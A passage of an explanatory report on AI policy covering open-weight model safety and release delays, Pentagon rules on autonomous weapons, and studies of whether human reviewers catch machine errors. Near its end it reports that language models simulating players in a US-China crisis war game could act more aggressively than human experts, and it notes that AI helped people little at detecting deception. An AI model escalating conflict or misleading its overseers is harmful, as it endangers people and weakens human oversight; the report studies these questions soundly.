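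That difference is part of a dispute over whether dangerous abilities should be public at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Both have a point, but Delangue's argument applies better to a technology company with its own security engineers than to most potential victims.

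For hacking, a delay of several months therefore seems worthwhile if defenders get the model during it. The case is less clear for other dangers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on the American models used for comparison. Vaccines and stockpiles generally take much longer to prepare than software fixes, so five months of warning would achieve less. Lending the model to a few dozen companies also wouldn't be an obvious way to use that time.

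### The models companies keep for themselves

All of these lags are measured between models that the public can use. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the public and the true frontier may be larger than any of the figures above.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to the news site Retraction Watch. The public could read the proofs but couldn't use the model that wrote them. Epoch's model data also lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", from May 2026, as unreleased.

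Most of this gap comes from companies' own decisions, not the government's. A company takes time to test a model, add safeguards and make it cheap enough to sell, and it may prefer to use an expensive model on its own research first. Some of these reasons are good, but the effect is that a few companies decide, mostly in private, how far ahead of everyone else they are.

Release control can widen the gap between public and internal models. Curran predicted that the gap would grow steadily under the new American policy, because it slows releases without slowing training. Mowshowitz expects a fixed delay instead. If every release comes two months late, the public stays two months further behind, and the delays don't accumulate. He is right about the length of the delay, provided the reviews don't get longer. But the gap in ability could still grow as Curran predicted if AI speeds up AI research,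 because two months would then bring more progress each year.

A longer restriction also gives the developer more time with little competition from its own customers. Unless the rules also covered internal deployment, the developer could use the model during that time to build the next one.

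## Do military rules require a human to make the final decision?

US military rules do not require a person to approve each attack. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the rules allow a weapon to choose and attack targets by itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. British, NATO and Chinese standards do not rule them out either. Governments come closest to promising that a human will make the final decision when the decision is whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

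Pentagon officials sometimes describe their own rules as stricter than they are. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed in June 2026 that a human operator had always been in the loop under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But the directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The Washington think tank CSIS had tried to correct this misunderstanding in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the directive's latest revision.

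### Three categories of weapon

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself in.
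- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

These roughly match having a human in, out of and on the loop. The match is imperfect because an operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to decide which tank to hit. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group.

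Some homing missiles also count as semi-autonomous even though they find their target after launch. The crew must follow procedures that make it likely that only the intended targets will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on. The human decision then depends on a prediction about what will be in view at that moment.

### What "appropriate" demands

The directive does require the military to test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. Operators must have training, and controls they can readily understand. The weapon has to finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or get more instructions. Anyone who orders its use or operates it must follow the law of war.

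But the directive sets no minimum amount of human judgment. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment over the use of force means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

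A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment well before an attack. If she knows that a valley contains only enemy armour, sending a weapon there to destroy tanks may be a careful decision. That still differs from looking at a vehicle and choosing to destroy it, because what is in the valley may have changed by the time the weapon arrives.

### Two reviews and a waiver

Most of the human approval in the directive concerns the weapon, not the attack. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials twice:

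1. Before formal development, the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design. It has to allow appropriate human judgment, keep attacks within limits of time and place, and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Lawyers also carry out a preliminary review.
2. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place. The three officials check that tests have borne out the design, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, and that lawyers have finished their review.

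A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings means starting again with both reviews.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews if they aren't intended to have an autonomous mode. So are certain operator-supervised weapons for defending bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones, provided they attack equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt.

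The deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. A waiver leaves the other requirements in place, including human judgment, testing and the armed services' own legal reviews, but senior officials no longer check whether the weapon meets them. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, and has asked for a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

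### What the directive leaves out

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or weapons that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". An AI agent that broke into an enemy's power grid without human approval would need no review under the directive, though other military and legal rules might still restrict it. This leaves a large gap in the argument that humans will keep the final decision, because hacking was the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos.

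The directive also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. Software that recommends targets may not count as a weapon, even if a pilot bombs whatever it recommends. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, the rules focus on the drone, even though much of the decision is made before anyone launches it.

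The directive also covers only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

### One munition under the rules

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle an area before diving on a target. Anduril, an American defence company, makes two, the Altius 600 and 700. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with each other. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target.

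Suppose that an army brigade has a munition with these abilities and wants to destroy enemy tanks. It could use the munition in four ways:

| What the operator does | Pentagon category | Does a person choose the tank? | Two senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the video of one tank and orders the attack | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Selects a column of six tanks and lets the munition pick one | Semi-autonomous | Only the column | No |
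| Sends it to attack any enemy tank in a valley, then watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, but the operator can stop it | Yes |
| Gives the same order, with no radio link | Autonomous | No | Yes |

The first two uses are exempt from the reviews only if the munition has no intended autonomous mode. If the brigade wants to be able to switch among all four uses, the munition needs both reviews.

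People make many decisions even in the last case. Officials approve the munition twice, lawyers examine it, a commander chooses the valley and the hour, and an operator launches it. After launch, though, nobody has to confirm that the vehicle below is a tank or notice if a bus stops beside it. If the munition can't complete the attack as the commander intended, it has to break off, because it has no radio link to receive further instructions.

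The line between the second and third uses can also become unclear during an attack. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If each tank still counts as part of the group the operator selected, the swarm is semi-autonomous and can continue. If not, it is searching for its own targets, which the Pentagon may never have approved it to do. The directive does not settle the question, and the drones may have to continue or stop before a person can consider it.

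It is unclear whether the United States has fielded anything like the fourth version. Just Security found no reports of fully autonomous American offensive weapons, but no official denial either. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U, a Russian munition deployed in 2025, can select and attack targets without an operator.

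### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year thereafter. His memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but it also directs national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It does not specify whether the directive should keep "appropriate levels of human judgment".

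It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, or what it changed if it did. Under a 2023 law, the defence secretary has to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but he does not have to tell the public. The 2023 version is therefore still the best guide to the rules.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, worried that a rushed rewrite would weaken testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned of attacks on friendly troops and on civilians in countries that host American forces. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack, hoping that the host country would then close its bases or airspace to the United States.

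Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was calmer about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. This is a fair point about malfunctions, since commanders don't want drones that attack their own troops. It is less reassuring about human judgment, because a reliable weapon can still attack without anyone deciding whether that particular attack is a good idea.

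The Pentagon also plans to field many more autonomous systems. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to begin operating by October 2027. If the command wants autonomous weapons quickly and in large numbers, two senior reviews for each new type could come to seem like one of the barriers Trump wants removed.

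### What Congress might make law

A directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote. The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains, the text that the Armed Services Committee approved in June would keep the review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require weapons to allow:

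- supervision by a human operator
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that enables manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly added a requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

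A strict reading of the Senate text could rule out the munition with no radio link, because nobody could supervise it or call it off. That would be a major change from the current directive, which lets officials approve such a weapon. But the committee probably didn't intend that, since it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, so a person watching a screen with a stop button could meet the requirement.

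Testing is another weakness. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. The committee version of that bill told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but let it decide more of the details. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on, which still had to pass both chambers. The negotiators were free to change or drop the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons, so those rules were not yet law.

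### Standards in other countries

Like the American policy, the standard Britain's defence ministry adopted in 2022 did not require a person to approve each attack, though it sounds stricter. It ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but setting a weapon's limits in advance could count as that involvement.

NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. NATO's principles cover who is accountable if the use of a system goes wrong, but they don't require anyone to approve an attack beforehand.

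China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines those weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, attacks indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. This definition would seem to exclude any weapon with a working off switch, and few armies would want a weapon that met it.

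Many other states want international law to require "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally want people to understand how a weapon will behave, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to step in. Even this standard doesn't always require a person to approve each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to strictly limit the rest. Under that approach, an automatic missile defence system could remain legal.

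### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The United States has not supported a ban. In 2023 it instead promoted a non-binding declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

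In September 2025, 42 states in the expert group jointly declared that its draft was good enough to start negotiations. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the United States, which preferred "judgment", and stricter states, which wanted "control".

The UN had hoped to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and Just Security reported in July that the talks had not met their main goals. The expert group had to finish its work in time for a November 2026 conference of the existing treaty's members, but its task was only to draft elements of a possible agreement. Even if every country had accepted them, states would still have had to negotiate and ratify a treaty, so the UN was always unlikely to have binding rules in force by the end of the year.

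Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to a statement from his office. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to secure a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so Britain will face many of the same disagreements about what "control" means. A general promise would be easier to secure than a rule about who must approve an attack, but it would change less.

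### Is the flexible wording justified?

Defence against missiles is the clearest case for not requiring human approval. If eight missiles appear over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship, each travelling at 900 metres a second, they will arrive in 30 seconds. An operator who had to approve each shot would have less than four seconds per missile, even if he started at once and the ship's guns fired instantly. The targets are also unmanned, so a mistaken shot is less likely to kill someone than a mistaken attack on a vehicle.

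However, this case supports an exception for missile defence more than a flexible rule for every weapon. The directive already exempts defensive systems from the senior reviews. A law could require human approval for attacks on people and vehicles while letting a ship defend itself automatically.

Jamming is a harder problem for a strict rule. If an enemy cuts the radio link, an operator can't approve anything, so the weapon must either act alone or do nothing. Operators can partly solve this by selecting the target before they lose contact. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups, and the drones could continue after losing their signal. This works well for parked aircraft but much less well for a mobile missile launcher that nobody has found yet, so a strict rule would put a military at a real disadvantage.

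The US government also argues that automation can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. That may be true, but much of this benefit comes from better identification and steering, which semi-autonomous weapons already have. To justify removing the operator, the Pentagon would need to show that the weapon does better alone than with a person who can reject its choice.

The main objection to "appropriate levels" is that the phrase forbids very little. An official can defend almost any arrangement as appropriate to the circumstances, including one in which the last human decision comes hours before the attack. Supporters would reply that the reviews are meant to stop unreasonable arrangements, but outsiders cannot easily check how strict those reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told the defence technology news site DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment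 on the review process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch wants transparent reviews, limited waivers and a treaty to back them up.

A stricter standard would also be hard to verify. The four uses of the loitering munition can involve the same drone, so an inspector who saw it in a warehouse could not tell which use an army planned. Even after an attack, the wreckage might not show whether an operator had approved the strike. The records in the Senate bill would help American investigators, but governments have little reason to show their targeting logs to an enemy. Countries that doubt each other's compliance have a reason to keep their own rules loose.

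On balance, the case for flexibility is strong for defence against missiles, reasonable where jamming is severe, and weak for attacks in which an operator has a working link and enough time to look. For such attacks, the directive adds only a requirement to review the weapon beforehand, so it would still allow the munition to choose a tank even while an operator was watching with a clear picture.

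### Nuclear launch

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use them. The statement was not a treaty and had no verification system. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

American law has been less definite. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but this is a statement of policy, not a ban. The Senate committee's 2027 text would outright prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023.

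Agreement is easier on nuclear weapons partly because leaders already want a human to make the decision. A president gains little by letting software start a nuclear war without his approval, but a commander may gain a real advantage by removing a drone's human operator.

Speed also matters less. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to reach another continent, which is very little time to make such a decision but far longer than a ship has to stop an incoming missile. Countries with nuclear submarines can also wait, since an attack is unlikely to destroy all the submarines. And a mistaken launch would do so much harm that saving a few minutes would rarely be worth the added risk. A country therefore has less reason to cheat on the promise, even though others would struggle to detect the cheating.

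The promise covers only a small part of how AI could affect a nuclear decision. A computer could still analyse the warning data, estimate the enemy's intentions and suggest which cities or bases to strike. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the Senate committee did not adopt it. In the United States the president has sole authority to order a launch, so the final human decision could be made by one person with a few minutes to judge a machine's warning.

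## Do people with the final say catch a machine's mistakes?

People who can overrule a machine catch some of its mistakes, but how many they catch varies widely between experiments. They also reject some of its good advice. Requiring a person to approve every decision can therefore improve or worsen the results, depending largely on whether the person is better at the task than the machine.

### Cadets and civilians

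Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Both groups had an average age of about 22, and everyone had attended university. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version of the autonomous weapons directive.)

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds a "team member", either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

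In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets didn't catch all of the other 91.7% of wrong advice, because some had already made the same mistake and had no answer to change.

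Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds. The public managed 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

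Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting the tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, where an officer who relies on such a label is relying on whoever did the testing, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

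The public's results came from an earlier, much larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out whether people who understand AI rely on it more sensibly.

In the study, people with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice the most. They had a 25% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right, but people with the most background also seemed to choose better. Among people who had done badly during practice, nearly 70% of the changes made by those with the most AI background were corrections rather than new mistakes, compared with about 50% for those with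 little background.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students use a simple flight simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer that alerted them to events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told the students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the computer was not.

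In six of the 100 events, the computer failed to alert the students using it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, found that they missed 41% of these events, while students without the computer missed only 3%. In another six, the computer gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

Researchers call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and a commission error when a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Giving a person the final decision mainly guards against commission errors, because the person reviews what the machine proposes. If targeting software fails to mark a building as a hospital, nothing prompts the operator to check whether it is one.

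On average, the students thought the computer's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So warning people that a machine makes mistakes may not stop them from relying on it. Although the computer introduced some new mistakes, it prevented more, so students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Professional pilots can make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, though they later said the message alone would not have been enough evidence.

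Several differences between the studies may explain why the students followed so much more bad advice than the cadets. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice and had only one picture to think about, while the students were busy steering. The simulator's computer was also usually right, while the cadets' adviser was wrong half the time. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. Military software would probably be more like the simulator, since armies want reliable systems and operators have other work to do.

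### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice even though they would do better to follow it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion in 2015. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was still more accurate than they were. People also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistakes, according to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

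It is harder to say how common this is. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both cadets and the public, but that figure is probably misleading because it seems to count every round in which the AI was right and the participant didn't change their answer, even when they already agreed with it. Most cadets could identify the aircraft themselves, so they often had no need to change their answer.

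Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from American courts, where many judges see a computer's estimate of how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies showing that judges often overrule recommendations to release people, which raises the number in jail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to such a tool but later drifted back towards their old habits. Some overrides are right, because a judge may know something that the tool ignores. But Green also cites evidence that judges are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, which is hard to defend as better judgment.

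### A worked example

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of reviewers should measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. If the test measured only caught errors, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score despite being useless.

In this example with invented numbers, a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong. A reviewer rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

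- Of the 50 wrong recommendations, the reviewer rejects 20 and approves 30.
- Of the 950 right recommendations, the reviewer rejects 47.5 on average and approves 902.5.

Without the reviewer, there would have been 50 wrong decisions. With the reviewer, there are 77.5, made up of 30 machine errors that the reviewer missed and 47.5 correct recommendations that the reviewer rejected. Review prevented 20 of the machine's errors but made the decisions less accurate overall.

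Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The reviewer loses 47.5 good recommendations to stop 20 bad ones, so review is worthwhile if a bad one does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as losing a good one. More generally, if the machine's error rate is *e* and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of wrong recommendations and *f* of right ones, the break-even ratio is:

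(1 − e)f / (ec)

The table shows what happens with other machines and reviewers.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Errors that pass | Good ones lost | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 10 | 47.5 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 80% | 15% | 10 | 142.5 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 120 | 40 | 0.5 |
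| 1% | 40% | 5% | 6 | 49.5 | 12.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

If the reviewer catches twice as many errors, the number that get through falls from 30 to 10. But if the reviewer does this just by being more suspicious of everything, as in the third row, the number of good recommendations lost triples.

Improving the machine helps even more. With a 1% error rate, 1,000 recommendations contain 10 errors, and the original reviewer catches 4 and lets only 6 through. But to stop those 4 errors, the reviewer still rejects about 50 good recommendations. People also find it difficult to stay alert for something that happens once in a hundred cases. If the reviewer becomes complacent and catches only 10% of errors, 9 of the 10 get through.

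For attacks on people, a reviewer may be well worth having even at a ratio of 12, because killing a bus full of children is far more than 12 times as bad as delaying a legitimate strike. The same reviewer could be dangerous in missile defence, where wrongly rejecting a warning could sink the ship.

### When the pair does worse than its stronger member

In the example, the reviewer's skill is fixed, but people's ability to spot a machine's errors depends on how well they know the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

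On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The pair did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from a single study show the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
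|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. People were good at recognising birds, so they could tell when the AI was wrong. They did little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they often overruled the AI when it was right.

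If that explanation is correct, a human reviewer becomes more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it as AI improves, which is a serious problem for the final-decision argument. Human review of important decisions may still be worthwhile, because average accuracy counts a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one. But a reviewer who is worse than the machine at the task needs some other advantage, such as information the machine lacks.

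Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers' small checks missed.

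Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked more directly at how many of an AI's errors people could catch. They gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and to more than 420 people. The questions tested knowledge, reading of long documents and detection of deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the people's majority vote was right on 49.9%.

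The model was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. Since the model was wrong on about 31%, the majority had the right answer for roughly 29% of the model's errors. Even a perfect way of choosing between the two answers could not have fixed the rest. Xu and colleagues chose based on how confident each side was, which raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

People do catch a machine's mistakes in some cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI system to check whether court judgments met a list of legal requirements. They caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did better than either the system or unassisted people. One likely reason is that each requirement was a separate question that they could check in the case documents. Few operators deciding whether a distant vehicle is a rocket launcher can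 check a system's answer so easily.

### What improves review

Training can help if it explains automation bias. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka compared several ways to reduce errors among 144 students. Those who learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) for those with ordinary training. Learning about the bias did not reduce omission errors.

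Telling students that they must check every instruction didn't help significantly, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second person didn't help either, which is a reason to doubt rules that rely on two signatures. But the second person also had arithmetic to do, so a partner with no other duties might do better.

Accountability may help if people take it seriously. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But trying to create this feeling by holding pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming evidence that had not been there, so an operator who is asked afterwards whether she checked a target may give an honest but wrong answer.

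Another approach, which Green considers promising, is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that make people stop and think. According to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), these techniques reduce over-reliance, but people like them less than easier interfaces. They also aren't a complete solution. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people using such techniques generally still judged AI-written work less accurately when it contained planted errors than when it had none.

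Explanations from the AI are a less reliable way to help people catch its mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from explanations. The 2026 version found that explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but that could happen because people accepted more of a good AI's answers, even if they caught no more of its mistakes.

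Giving people and AI different parts of a task looks more promising. Both the 2026 meta-analysis and Xu and colleagues found better results with this approach. In Xu's experiment, the model broke difficult questions into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to a person. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on a test of reading long texts and by 10 on a test of looking up facts. It did not rise on detecting deception, the skill a person would need to catch an AI trying to mislead them.

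Reviewers also need enough time, though these experiments provide little evidence of how much. People in the nine-country study changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they had less time and the pictures also hid more of the aircraft.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on those cases. This makes sense for exam marking, where a missed error loses a student a few points, but it is harder to accept when each unchecked item is a possible attack.

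### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Green argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm by making people comfortable with systems that governments shouldn't use. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument goes roughly like this:

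1. Officials know that an algorithm makes mistakes or ignores important facts.
2. They allow its use on the condition that a person can overrule it.
3. People are bad at knowing when to overrule it.
4. So the mistakes remain, but officials and the public worry about them less.

Green adds that giving people the final say shifts blame onto them. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

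Green makes a similar criticism of a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a computer's risk score when sentencing offenders, partly because the judges could disagree with it. Green argues that if the court would not trust the score on its own, there was little evidence that adding a judge made it trustworthy.

The argument is strongest when officials use human review as a reason not to fix or test the machine. It is less convincing as a claim that reviewers can't help, since Green himself cites a Pennsylvania child-welfare agency where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The later experiments suggest review works better when people know the task well and can check the answer.

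Green wants to put the burden of proof on agencies rather than remove the reviewer and leave the machine in charge. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval.

The Pentagon's two senior reviews of autonomous weapons do something similar, though not in public. But weapons whose targets an operator selects are generally exempt. If Green is right, that exemption is a mistake, because an operator who approves whatever the software suggests provides little more protection than no operator, yet the weapon avoids the reviews.

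### What might change without people?

War games offer some evidence about what would happen if AI replaced human decision-makers. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis, then had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, simulate the players. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive.

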